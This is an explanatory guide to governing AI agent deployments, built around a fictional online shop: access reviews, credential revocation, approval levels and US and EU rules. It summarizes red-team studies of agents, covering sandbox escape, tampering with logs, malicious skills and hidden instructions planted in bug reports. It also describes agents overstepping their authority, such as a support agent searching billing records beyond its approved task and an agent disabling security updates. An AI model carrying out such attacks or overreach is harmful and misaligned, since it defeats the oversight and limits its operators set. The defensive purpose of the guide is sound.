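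Experiments should run in separate cloud accounts from production. An intruder who takes over the account for the shop's forgotten test server can use the test resources and run up a bill, but doesn't get the production systems. The shop can also close the whole account when the trial ends, which removes servers that nobody remembers. The separation fails if a developer copies a production key or a customer database into the test account, or if both accounts trust the same build process. A budget on the test account may not cap the bill, since cloud budgets often only send an alert.

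### What happened when researchers attacked four agents

Pirch and Horlboge's team tested several of these protections in May 2026. Their study compares an agent to an operating system, such as Windows or Linux, which has to stay secure even when a user is careless or malicious. In this comparison, the model is the untrusted user, the agent's tools are the functions through which programs request files or network access, and the software that runs the agent is the system's core, which should enforce the rules.

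The team chose four open-source agents that run on a user's own machine. OpenClaw is the popular original, released in November 2025. IronClaw is a version built for security, and Nanobot is a deliberately small one. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw itself inside a container with extra restrictions. The team used the recommended settings wherever possible. They also followed Nanobot's documentation and turned on its sandbox, which is off by default.

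The team tried 16 attacks, either by sending the agent messages or by installing a malicious skill (a package that teaches the agent a new task). Each agent ran in a virtual machine that the team reset before every test. A monitor in the operating system recorded what happened, which is better than trusting the agent's own account. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

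| Successful attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misusing tools (2) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Crossing between users or skills (5) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Getting out of the sandbox or reading protected data (5) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contacting forbidden people or websites (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Tampering with logs or security checks (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
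| Attacks that applied to the agent | 16 | 12 | 15 | 16 |

IronClaw's total is low partly because it has fewer features, so four of the attacks did not apply to it. The totals also give reading another user's conversations the same weight as extracting the agent's standard instructions, which may contain nothing secret.

The most informative comparison is between OpenClaw and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw with added restrictions. These stopped five attacks: changing the agent's code, changing its configuration, reading environment variables, collecting stored credentials and fetching arbitrary web pages. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, was the only one of the four from which attackers could collect credentials. This is good evidence that a sandbox can protect credentials without any improvement in the model.

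Two attacks worked on all four agents. A user who was allowed to message the agent could read other users' data and make the agent message people it wasn't supposed to contact. The attackers didn't have to escape from a sandbox, because the model could already reach other users' sessions and the agents had permission to send messages. The shop would have the same problem if one support agent kept all customers' conversations in a shared folder. Giving each customer a separate session and workspace would help more than using a stronger container.

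Pirch and colleagues ran the main tests with an open model, Qwen 3.5, then repeated them on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5. Most attacks still worked, some after the team reworded them, though GPT-5.5 didn't leak other users' data within the test budget. Newer models may refuse more often. All four agents were less than seven months old and changing quickly, so current versions could score differently. The study didn't cover coding agents or agent-building platforms such as Langflow.

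## How to review and revoke an AI deployment's access

An agent that starts with only the access it needs may have far more a few months later, because people keep adding tools, data and keys. An access review is a check of who or what holds which permissions, why, and whether they should keep them. At the online shop, it would have seven steps:

1. Find every agent the company runs, including those nobody registered.
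2. Name one person as the owner of each agent.
3. List the agent's tools and credentials.
4. Compare the permissions it has with the ones it has used.
5. Remove the permissions it doesn't need.
6. Test that the removed permissions no longer work and that the agent still does its job.
7. Set a date on which the remaining access ends unless the owner renews it.

Access reviews are much older than AI agents. Control AC-6(7) in NIST's security catalog requires organizations to check periodically whether people still need their privileges and to remove those they don't. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists planned versions of the catalog for single agents and groups of agents. The only outline so far covers predictive AI, so companies have to adapt the general rules themselves.

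### How to find agents that nobody registered

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for finding AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Although 68% of respondents were confident that they could see their organization's agents, 82% had discovered at least one unknown agent in the past year. They most often found these agents in internal automation and scripts (51%) and on AI model platforms (47%), so scanning for servers isn't enough to find them all.

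| Where to search | What to look for | What the search misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills and expense claims | Charges for AI models, and servers nobody can explain | Free accounts, and agents on servers with another known use |
| Network scans and traffic logs | Login pages of agent-building platforms, and connections to model providers | Agents hosted by other companies, and laptops that are switched off |
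| Token grants | Outside apps that employees have connected to email, files or GitHub | Agents that use a pasted API key |
| Code repositories | MCP configuration files, model providers' software libraries, and keys | Agents built without code, and employees' personal accounts |

The bills are the easiest place to start. The shop's forgotten test server probably appears there as a small monthly charge. The shop should scan its network addresses from both inside and outside, including default ports such as Langflow's 7860.

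Administrators of email, file storage and GitHub can usually see which apps employees have approved through OAuth, and with what scopes. Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* describes how one such approval led to a breach at Vercel, which hosts websites. An employee adopted an outside AI tool, malware later compromised the tool's vendor, and an OAuth token with too many permissions let the attacker into Vercel's internal systems. A scan of Vercel's own servers wouldn't have found that tool.

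Repository searches should include private code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that internal repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets. About 28% of the incidents it covers began outside repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira, so the shop should search its chat and ticket systems too.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't in it. Denying access also helps find the owners of unregistered agents, who will soon ask why their agents stopped working. An organization might first announce a deadline for registering agents, in case an unregistered one does important work.

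### The inventory record

Companies differ on who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. In a survey covered by Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 28% of organizations held security or IT responsible, 25% developers, and 18% business or product owners, while 15% were unsure. The owner in the inventory should be a named person who understands what the agent is for and can have it switched off, even if someone else has the authority to approve it.

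Suppose the shop reviews the support agent's original design, with its four credentials. Its record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer customers' questions about their own orders, and propose corrections to the help pages |
| Owner and deputy | The support manager, and the developer who built the agent |
| Stage | Pilot |
| Location | One Langflow server |
| Model and autonomy | The exact model version; the agent answers customers without human approval |
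| Untrusted input | Customers' messages and photos |
| Tools | Order lookup, photo viewer, GitHub |
| Credentials and issuers | Model key (LiteLLM), storage key (cloud provider), database login (database), owner's token (GitHub) |
| Logs | Langflow, LiteLLM, storage, database, firewall and GitHub |
| How to stop it | Cut the server's network connections and revoke all four credentials |
| Last review | December 1, 2026 |
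| Access ends | March 1, 2027, unless the owner renews it |

The record should name each credential, its issuer and where the agent keeps it, but never contain the secret itself. Otherwise, a thief who got into the record could take every secret. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, recommends a similar record before a company approves an agent. It also recommends giving every tool its own owner, approved version and review date, and tracing one finished task back through all its steps to the person who requested it. If the shop can't trace a single order lookup this way, its logs won't be much use in an investigation.

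### What to keep, narrow or remove

The reviewer then makes one decision for each permission. The evidence below is invented, and assumes that the shop has 90 days of logs.

| Permission | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Run models for up to $100 a day | Daily use, with $60 spent on the busiest day | Keep |
| Read 40 storage buckets | The agent opened files in only one, which holds photos and invoices | Narrow to that bucket |
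| Read and change the order database | Many lookups, no changes | Narrow to a read-only view without names and addresses |
| Propose changes to the help-page repository | 14 proposals | Keep, using a separate account |
| Read and change 59 other repositories | No use | Remove |
| Change GitHub settings and members | No use | Remove |
| Connect to any internet address | Connections to four services | Narrow to those four |

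One token provides all the GitHub permissions, so the shop has to issue a narrower credential and revoke the old one. Because GitHub logs the agent's actions under the owner's name, the reviewer also needs Langflow's record of the tools the agent ran.

Usage logs are imperfect evidence of which permissions an agent needs. An agent may use a permission only during the January returns season, so 90 days of logs from the autumn would make that permission look unnecessary. An agent may also use permissions it shouldn't have. ISACA gives the example of an agent authorized to draft replies to support tickets. To improve its answers, the agent also looks up purchase histories, checks billing records and searches complaint logs. Its credentials allow all of this, but nobody approved it.

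A better test is to take a permission away and see whether the agent can still do its work. *SkillScope* (2026) does something similar for agents' installable skills. It runs a task, removes one action from the skill and runs the task again. If the second run still achieves the user's goal, the action was unnecessary for that task. The shop could have a test copy of the support agent answer 50 old complaints with the narrower permissions, and review any it can no longer handle. Because its tests can't cover every future task, *SkillScope* keeps the unnecessary actions but lets them run only when a user's task explicitly calls for them. The shop could write down how to restore a removed permission and who has to agree.

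After the change, the reviewer should try to open one of the other repositories with the agent's new credential. That request should fail, while a routine order lookup and a proposal to change a help page should succeed.

### What penetration testers found

A list of permissions can miss access that comes from the server itself. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues (published May 2026) tested two proprietary products, the GitHub assistant that could open copies of other customers' code and a feature for building chatbot agents. The chatbot feature's container still held certificates and environment variables with the addresses of internal services, and it could connect to any address on the internet. Files from one session remained available in later ones, so one user might have been able to read another's data.

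The GitHub assistant's developers treated a user's request to examine a bug report as consent to "any and all actions performed by the agent". But the testers could put instructions in a bug report that were invisible to a person reading the page. A reviewer therefore shouldn't keep a dangerous permission just because a person starts each task.

The existing monitoring didn't flag the malicious activity either, because it came from trusted internal services rather than outside addresses. The logs didn't always include the agent's internal steps, which investigators would need to work out why it acted as it did.

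The shop can check for these problems in an afternoon. Someone logs in to the agent's environment, looks for leftover secrets and tries to contact an outside website. They leave a harmless file, start a new session and check whether the file remains. Then they ask whoever watches the alerts if any of this showed up. Two products are too few to show how common such weaknesses are, and the testers had the application's code to speed up their work on the GitHub assistant. But both products came from companies with formal development and review processes, so passing an ordinary software review is weak evidence that an agent's environment is free of such weaknesses.

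### How common unused and excessive permissions are

Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* found that nobody had used 65.4% of "agentic chatbots" since their creation, though the chatbots' access remained active. An agentic chatbot is a chat assistant, such as a custom version of ChatGPT, that an employee has connected to company systems or data. The figure is often repeated as if it applied to all AI agents, but it leaves out coding agents on employees' computers and agents that run on a company's servers.

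Token Security reports that agents on employees' computers made up 68.6% of all agents at its customers. If it counted agents the same way throughout, chatbots were at most 31.4% of the total, and never-used chatbots were at most about 21% (0.314 × 0.654). Some chatbots have no live credentials and can only access files that an employee uploaded.

Token Security doesn't give the number of customers or chatbots, the dates, or how it determined that nobody had used them. Its customers may not be typical, and it sells software that finds this kind of problem. The figure is a good reason to look for abandoned chatbots but shouldn't be used as an estimate for agents in general. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, its chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, gives the plausible explanation that business users often create chatbots as quick experiments,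 outside normal review, and that the chatbots' access is hidden behind what looks like a helpful assistant.

*SkillScope* flagged 6,590 of 68,312 public agent skills, or about 10%, for taking at least one action that a task didn't authorize or need. On 200 hand-labeled skills, it caught 95 of the 100 with excessive actions and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. At the same error rates, only about 2,800 skills (4%) in the whole collection would have excessive actions, and more than half of the flags would be false alarms. This estimate is rough because it depends on just six wrong flags. The study measured what skills did in tests, so it doesn't show how many permissions companies had granted.

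Opinion surveys differ on whether AI agents have too much access. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that 74% of respondents said agents often receive more access than necessary. But Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that 94% of enterprises trust that their own agents don't have too much access, while only 33% enforce this. People may more readily believe that agents in general have too much access than that their own do. Cequence sells protection for AI agents, and neither survey measured what any agent could access.

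### Events that should trigger a new review

A quarterly review can be out of date within a day. If changes happen at random times, each one waits about 45 days on average for the next review. The shop should also review the support agent after any of these events:

| Event | Why the old review may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| Someone adds a tool or data source | The agent may reach new systems or read new untrusted text |
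| The server becomes reachable from the internet | Strangers can try its login page and any known flaws |
| The model changes, or the agent gains autonomy | The agent may use old permissions in new ways or without a human check |
| The owner leaves | Nobody may answer alerts, and the agent may be using the owner's token |
| A key leaks | A stranger may have the agent's permissions |
| The pilot ends | The access no longer has a purpose |

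New features are a common source of excess access. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that request more scopes as they gain features and keep them after developers retire those features. Okta, which sells identity management, describes a similar problem in *How to implement least privilege for AI agents*, where agents receive broad credentials during development and nobody reduces them afterward. An update to a tool can matter as much as a new tool, and ISACA recommends asking whether updates will trigger a new review before the agent uses them.

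An event can't trigger a review until someone hears about it. When an employee leaves, the personnel department could check the inventory for agents that employee owns. Open Security Architecture's copy of another NIST control, AC-2, similarly tells organizations to connect account management with departures and transfers, and to change shared credentials when someone leaves the group. For new tools, the organization could require an updated inventory record before anyone can merge the code.

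Scheduled reviews are still useful because people miss events that should trigger a review. LiteLLM failed to revoke its leaked master key for 136 days before the first known misuse, so a quarterly review that tested old keys would have fallen within that time. The rules for US government systems allow both kinds of review. Rise8, a software company, describes ongoing authorization, the repeated decision about whether a system may keep running, as "time-driven or event-driven".

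The end of a pilot is easy to miss because often nothing happens on that day. Only 21% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had a formal process for retiring agents. If the credentials expire on March 1 unless the support manager renews them, the shop doesn't have to remember to revoke them. Someone should warn the manager a couple of weeks earlier, since a forgotten renewal would leave customers without answers.

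### How to revoke access after a suspected compromise

Deleting a key from a file removes only that copy, and the service that issued the key will accept any other copy until someone revokes the key there. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked when it found them in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. It puts the share at 77% for secrets found in 2025. GitGuardian is a vendor, but testing whether a key works is fairly direct evidence. It blames the delay on companies' fear that replacing a key will interrupt a service, which is one reason the inventory should list everything that uses each key.

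Suppose the shop finds unfamiliar software on the support agent's server. It should do the following:

1. **Isolate the server.** Cut its network connections but leave it running, because switching it off erases the memory, which may show what the intruder was doing.
2. **Preserve evidence.** Copy the disk, the memory if possible, and the logs from every connected service to a place the intruder can't reach.
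3. **Revoke each credential at its issuer.** Isolation doesn't affect copies the intruder has already taken elsewhere.
4. **Replace dependent credentials.** These are any secrets that the stolen credentials could read, such as those the build process uses to publish software.
5. **Search the logs for use.** Start from the earliest time the intruder could have had access, which may be weeks before anyone noticed.
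6. **Look for backdoors.** Check for new accounts, keys, connected apps and scheduled tasks, and for changes to the build process.
7. **Prove that the old keys fail.** Then put a clean server into service with new ones.

The steps can overlap. If copying the disk takes an hour, someone else should revoke keys in the meantime, starting with the one that could do the most harm. For the shop, that is the GitHub owner's token, because it can be used to reach the production cloud account.

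Some access can survive even after the shop has canceled the right credential:

| Credential | Where to revoke it | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual model key | LiteLLM | A copy in the gateway's cache, for a short time |
| Storage key | Cloud provider | Temporary credentials that the thief has already obtained with it |
| Database login | Database | Connections that are already open |
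| GitHub owner's token | GitHub | Accounts, keys and code changes that the thief made with it |

The shop should check the logs for unusual actions as well as unfamiliar addresses. For the storage key, an unusual action might be one program reading thousands of invoices in a row. An empty log doesn't prove that nobody used a key, because the service may not record every request and the intruder may have deleted entries. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents where they can't write to the logs, and testing the response to a compromised agent in advance. The test would show the shop which keys nobody knows how to replace.

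A single rejected request may not prove that a deleted key has stopped working. Aikido Security, a software security company, found that some of Google's servers rejected a deleted API key within seconds, while others kept accepting it for up to 23 minutes. According to Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes*, the researchers created and deleted a key in each of ten trials over two days. They sent three to five requests a second until the key had failed for several minutes. The median time for a deleted key to stop working was about 16 minutes. Google first declined to fix the problem, then reopened the report on May 22, 2026, as a top-priority bug.

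Ten trials aren't enough to establish the longest possible delay, and Google may have shortened it since. The shop should therefore send a harmless request with the old key repeatedly for at least half an hour. It should send the same request with the new key, because the old key would also fail if the whole service were down. The log search should also cover the minutes after the deletion, when a thief with a Google key could still have downloaded files that the shop had uploaded to Gemini.

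### Whether reviews can keep up with agents

One objection to access reviews is that agents change too fast for them. A developer can connect a new tool in an afternoon, and an agent may combine its tools differently for each customer. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports a warning from the training organization SANS that existing processes don't scale to large numbers of machine accounts. If a person had to inspect every change, the review would either delay work or become a formality.

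The review sets limits, and automated checks enforce them until the next review, so the reviewer doesn't have to approve every action. For the support agent, the limits would be one storage bucket, one view of the database, one repository, four network destinations, $100 a day in model spending and an expiry date. Within those limits, the developer can rewrite the agent's instructions as often as needed. If the agent tries to open a second bucket, the storage service denies the request. Every night, a program compares the agent's actual permissions with the inventory record and alerts the owner to any difference. Anyone who wants to change the limits has to request a new review.

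A company has to turn the agent's purpose into rules that a program can check. Apelblat points out that "help the sales team" is too vague to enforce, and that the company has to specify which systems an agent may touch, which actions it may take, and when it must ask a person. The rules also need to stop actions outside the agent's scope. Only 11% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey block such actions automatically, while another 38% require human approval and 24% require a log entry.

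Asking a person to approve an agent's actions is often a weak check. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. The permission rules they wrote for an agent protected them relatively poorly. Most of the rules required the agent to ask first, and participants had approved most of the excessive actions that went ahead. The system used an AI model to classify each action before applying the rules, so the result may not hold for a fixed limit that an administrator sets on a storage key.

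Automated checks can't determine whether the limits still make sense. If the record allows the agent to read invoices it no longer needs, a nightly comparison against the record will keep finding no problem. Only someone who knows the agent's current job is likely to notice the unneeded access.

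## Who approves and answers for AI deployments

A company has to settle who grants an agent access and who decides when to remove it. Otherwise, someone who notices that an agent has access it no longer needs can't act. Approval can't wait for a formal launch, because a pilot may never have one.

### Three levels of approval

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend deploying agents in phases, giving them more access and autonomy in each, but leave companies to define the phases. The online shop could use three levels. A project's level depends on the most powerful thing the agent can do, whatever its developers call it.

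| | Level 1: fake data, no outside access | Level 2: real data, read-only | Level 3: power to change real systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The developer's team lead | The owner of the data and a security reviewer | The owner of each system the agent can change, and the manager who would bear the loss, after a security review |
| What must be in place | A named owner, a test account, a capped model key and an end date | The agent's own read-only credentials, a private network, a short list of permitted destinations, and logs | Everything from level 2, plus limits on each action, human approval for actions that are hard to undo, and a tested way to stop the agent |
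| Who can shut it down | The developer, the team lead or the security team | Those people, the data's owner and whoever is on call | Those people and any employee supervising the agent's work |
| What moves it up | A real record, an outside user or untrusted content | Any ability to write, send, delete or spend | Nothing, but a new system or a higher limit needs new approval |

Level 1 approval should take minutes, because little can go wrong. With a model key limited to $20 a day, a 30-day trial could cost the shop at most $600 if the gateway enforces the limit. "No outside access" has to mean that strangers can't reach the agent and that the agent can contact only the model gateway.

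Coding agents often don't meet that condition. If a developer starts one from an ordinary terminal, it inherits the developer's cloud and GitHub credentials, which puts it at level 3 even if all the project's data is fake. The shop could prepare a container without those credentials, approve it once, and let developers use it for any level 1 project.

The data's owner approves level 2 because the developer may not know how much harm a leak of customers' addresses would do. An agent with read-only access can still leak data, for example by opening a web page whose URL contains a customer's details. Sending a message also counts as changing something, so a support agent that drafts replies for employees to send is at level 2 and moves to level 3 when it starts sending them itself.

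At level 3, the approver should accept a specific possible loss rather than a label such as "medium risk". If the support agent may issue 20 refunds a day of up to $50 each, the finance manager is accepting a loss of up to $1,000 a day. The agencies recommend grading actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also say that the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, must decide which actions need human approval, and that requests to delete logs should wait for human review.

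The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. This check is weaker if the agents run on the same model and read the same text, because one planted instruction might cause them all to approve.

Approval rules should be stored where the project's own administrators can't change them. At LiteLLM, anyone with the owner's stolen token could have removed the rule that a second account must approve each release.

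Stopping an agent should be easier than restarting it. A support worker who sees strange refunds should be able to stop the agent without finding a manager, since a false alarm only makes customers wait longer. Restarting it should require the owner's agreement. The stop button has to cut off the agent's credentials from outside, because an agent following planted instructions may not stop when told to. Someone also has to check for half-finished work, such as a refund that the bank has paid but the shop hasn't recorded. If the cause remains unclear, the agent can go back to drafting replies at level 2.

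### Who answers for a bad decision

The agencies recommend that a company's policies define legal accountability and who owns each risk. In their hypothetical example, a group of agents that approves payments together makes an error. Each agent handles only part of the decision and the logs are scattered, so nobody can tell which agent or design choice caused the error.

The shop can avoid some of this confusion by dividing responsibility in advance. If the agent refunds an undamaged kettle within its $50 limit, the finance manager answers for having accepted that risk. If it issues 200 refunds in a day, the developer answers for a limit that didn't work. The support manager, who owns the agent, answers for the decision to keep using it. These internal arrangements don't release the company from its obligations to customers.

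An employee who approves individual actions shouldn't become responsible for the whole design. Someone who reviews 300 requests a day will eventually miss a bad one, and the person who set that volume had more control over that outcome.

### The joint guidance of May 2026

CISA (2026) announced the guidance on May 1. Its six agencies come from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which contributed both CISA and NSA. They divide the risks into five categories:

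- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** for example, a company adds an outside component without reviewing it, or checks permissions only at start-up.
- **Behavior:** an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to keep a system running might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- **Structure:** faults spread between connected agents and tools. Agents may hand a vague task back and forth until the system runs out of resources, or treat another agent's invented answer as fact.
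- **Accountability:** nobody can work out why something happened or who was responsible.

The categories overlap. The agencies' procurement example, for instance, involves privilege, structure and accountability. An approver can still use the list to check whether a proposal covers more than prompt injection.

The agencies advise companies to handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks instead of treating it as a separate discipline. At the shop, the person who approves employees' access to the order database would also approve the agent's. The advice makes sense given how attackers have entered AI systems so far. A separate AI committee might focus on the model's answers and overlook an exposed login page or an unrevoked key.

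The agencies' most restrictive recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many organizations have already gone beyond that. The guidance opens by describing agents in critical infrastructure and defense that support "mission-critical capabilities", though the agencies give no figures on how common such use is. Ordinary business use often conflicts with the recommendation too, because a support agent reads customers' addresses and a coding agent may be able to publish software.

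The agencies aren't entirely consistent about how strictly to limit agents. They restrict agents to low-risk tasks in the introduction but advise "beginning with" such tasks in the conclusion. The guidance also includes safeguards for high-impact actions, which would have little purpose if nobody used agents for them. A company could reasonably treat low-risk use as the default and require a named manager to justify each exception at level 3. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since the company might simplify or drop the task.

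### NIST's overlays for agents don't exist in draft yet

A control overlay is a set of security controls selected and adapted for a particular kind of system. NIST is planning five for AI, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. They would draw on the agency's general security catalog, SP 800-53.

According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, NIST changed the project's name from COSAiS to COSIS on October 20, 2026, because a presidential order of September 29 requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The project's scope stayed the same, and NIST didn't release a new draft with the name change.

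NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. The outline is for discussion and precedes the first public draft. As of the October update, NIST listed no draft for either kind of agent system, so a vendor that advertises an agent as "COSIS compliant" is claiming to meet requirements that NIST hasn't written.

### Which rules are binding

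The joint guidance is voluntary, and NIST's planned overlays impose no duties on private companies. The following rules are binding on the groups listed.

| Rule | Whom it binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's directive BOD 26-04 | US federal civilian agencies | Updated policies since August 7, 2026; new repair deadlines from December 7, 2026 |
| FedRAMP's vulnerability rules | Cloud services certified for federal use | From December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March 7, 2027 |
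| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers of products on the EU market | Since September 11, 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, most other duties | Mainly the same manufacturers | From December 11, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, security of the most capable general-purpose models | Providers of those models | Since August 2, 2025 |

### US deadlines for known vulnerabilities

Federal agencies already have to meet the due date in each KEV entry. CISA (2026) issued BOD 26-04 on June 10 to set priorities more precisely. The deadline will depend on whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether the public can reach the server, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the attacker gains partial or total control.

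InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04* reproduces all 16 combinations. InfusionPoints sells help with compliance. These four, all for flaws that attackers can automate and that give them total control, are the most relevant to an agent-building platform:

| In the KEV catalog | Publicly exposed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in |
| Yes | No | 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in |
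| No | Yes | 3 days |
| No | No | 60 days |

Taking a server off the public internet therefore gives an agency 57 more days if the flaw isn't in the catalog, but no more time if it is. An agency gains most by doing this with its Langflow servers before attackers start using a flaw.

Checking for a break-in matters because installing an update doesn't cancel stolen keys. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA's accompanying guidance recommends collecting evidence before installing the critical update, and finishing a report within 72 hours of the KEV listing.

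A deadline can pass before a fix exists. thrunt's *Langflow Code Injection Vulnerability*, a copy of the KEV record for CVE-2026-33017, lists an April 8 due date, but Langflow didn't release a fixed version until April 14. The record required agencies to apply the vendor's mitigations or stop using the product. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls CISA's new deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and criticizes the agency for not addressing flaws that have no patch.

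Wiley Rein also worries that people will mistake the directive for a schedule that every organization must follow. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) covers only federal civilian systems, and exempts national security systems and certain military and intelligence ones. Contractors must comply if their contracts require it. Cloud providers face a separate requirement from FedRAMP (2026), which certifies their services for federal use and will revoke the certification of any that still don't follow its new rules after March 7, 2027. The shop has none of these duties, though it could use the table to decide what to fix first.

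### EU duties for manufacturers, providers and deployers

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines. A manufacturer that learns of such a problem has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. The final report is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

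The reporting duty falls on manufacturers. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says that "all entities" must now report, which is too broad. Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*, an annotated copy of the law, defines a manufacturer as a person or company that develops a product, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name, even free of charge. A volunteer who shares code as a hobby generally isn't a manufacturer, because commercial activity also matters. Organizations that support open-source projects without selling them, known as stewards, will have reporting duties later, according to the *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

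Running Langflow and LiteLLM on its own servers doesn't make the shop a manufacturer. The shop might be the manufacturer of the free plugin its developer maintains if it markets the plugin in the EU as part of its business. IBM and the company behind LiteLLM are more likely to be manufacturers, because they offer software under their own names as part of a business.

The malicious release of LiteLLM in October shows how short the deadlines are. The company learned of it shortly before 13:00 UTC on October 21. If LiteLLM counts as a manufacturer and the release as a severe incident, the early warning was due by about 13:00 the next day and the full notification by about 13:00 on October 24. Meanwhile, the company was revoking credentials across all its systems, so a manufacturer should decide in advance who files the report.

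Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the reporting duty covers products already on the market, including those the manufacturer no longer supports. The law firm adds that manufacturers don't have to search their old products for problems, but must report exploitation once they know about it. A researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger the duty to report a vulnerability, because that duty requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it.

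The AI Act instead distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. The shop is the deployer of its support agent and probably also the provider, since it assembled the agent and runs it under its own name.

A company's duties depend largely on whether its system is "high-risk", a legal category that includes many uses in hiring, education and credit. Providers of high-risk systems must make them resistant to attacks, and deployers must assign competent people to oversee them. An agent that answers questions about kettles is unlikely to qualify, but one that ranks the shop's job applicants probably would. Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission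 proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. A company with a high-risk system should check its exact date in the amended law rather than in an older summary.

### Whether agents need new identity rules

Neither US nor EU law settles how a company should identify an agent and record whose authority it acts under. In *Back to the Future*, NIST's identity specialists argue that companies should build on existing standards. They point out that shared passwords, permanent keys and excessive permissions were problems long before agents.

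The incidents mostly support them. LiteLLM gave its agent platform an owner's token when a limited account would have been enough, and the GitHub MCP attack worked because one token gave access to every repository. LiteLLM and the GitHub user could have prevented this without a new standard.

SpruceID (2026), which sells identity software, told NIST that agents lack a layer that links identity to capabilities, the specific things an agent may do. It proposes assigning both to the environment where an agent runs. It also wants authorization policies to be digitally signed so that different systems can check them, and wants an agent that needs more access to send a self-contained request to a person or another authorized agent.

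Readers raised related objections in comments on the NIST post. One argued that an agent can switch tools or delegate work after receiving permission, leaving each authorization valid but the result different from what the person intended. Another, from the company Hushmesh, argued that agents from different organizations inherit each other's weak points, such as badly managed keys, and that extending existing standards can't solve this. Some commenters were promoting their own products, but the problems they describe are real.

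NIST's specialists partly agree. They write that the standards will have to evolve, and mention work on carrying an authorization's limits over from one agent to the next. They also acknowledge that a business may not be able to tell a customer from the customer's agent, especially if the customer has given the agent a password. The six agencies also warn that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents.

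The disagreement is therefore mostly about agents that cross company boundaries or change their plans midway. Existing standards are enough for the shop's order lookup. If customers start sending their own agents to request refunds, the shop will need a way to check what each customer authorized, which better credentials for its own agent won't provide.

### Whether strict approval drives staff to unapproved tools

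The argument for strict approval is that people under pressure to deliver grant too much access. NIST's specialists say early agent projects put features and immediate value ahead of security. LiteLLM relaxed its release rule to publish more often, and an attacker exploited the change within days, though the owner's token would also have let the attacker remove the stricter rule.

The opposing argument is that employees will avoid a slow process, leaving the company with agents it doesn't know about. At Vercel, a breach began with an outside AI tool that an employee had adopted. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 82% of respondents had discovered at least one unknown agent in the past year. NIST's specialists warn that consumers will keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the "secure path" is also the "easy path". One commenter said the same applies in companies, where people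 choose insecure arrangements because they are the fastest way to get an agent working.

None of this evidence compares strict companies with lenient ones. Unknown agents could be a reaction to strict rules, but they could equally result from having no rules and therefore nowhere to register an agent. The Vercel case doesn't establish that the employee was avoiding an approval process.

Strict approval rules can also fail when everyone follows them. NIST's specialists compare frequent approval requests to an attack in which thieves send login prompts to someone's phone until the person accepts one. Employees who get too many requests from an agent may start clicking "allow" without reading them. This is a good argument against requiring approval for every action, but a weak one against reviewing an agent before it gets access to real systems.

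The three levels are meant to concentrate delay on the deployments where a mistake would do the most harm. BOD 26-04 follows similar reasoning, allowing three days for the most dangerous flaws and setting no fixed number of days for some others. The shop could promise a level 1 decision the same day and a level 2 decision within two working days, and provide a ready-made container so that the approved route is also the quickest.

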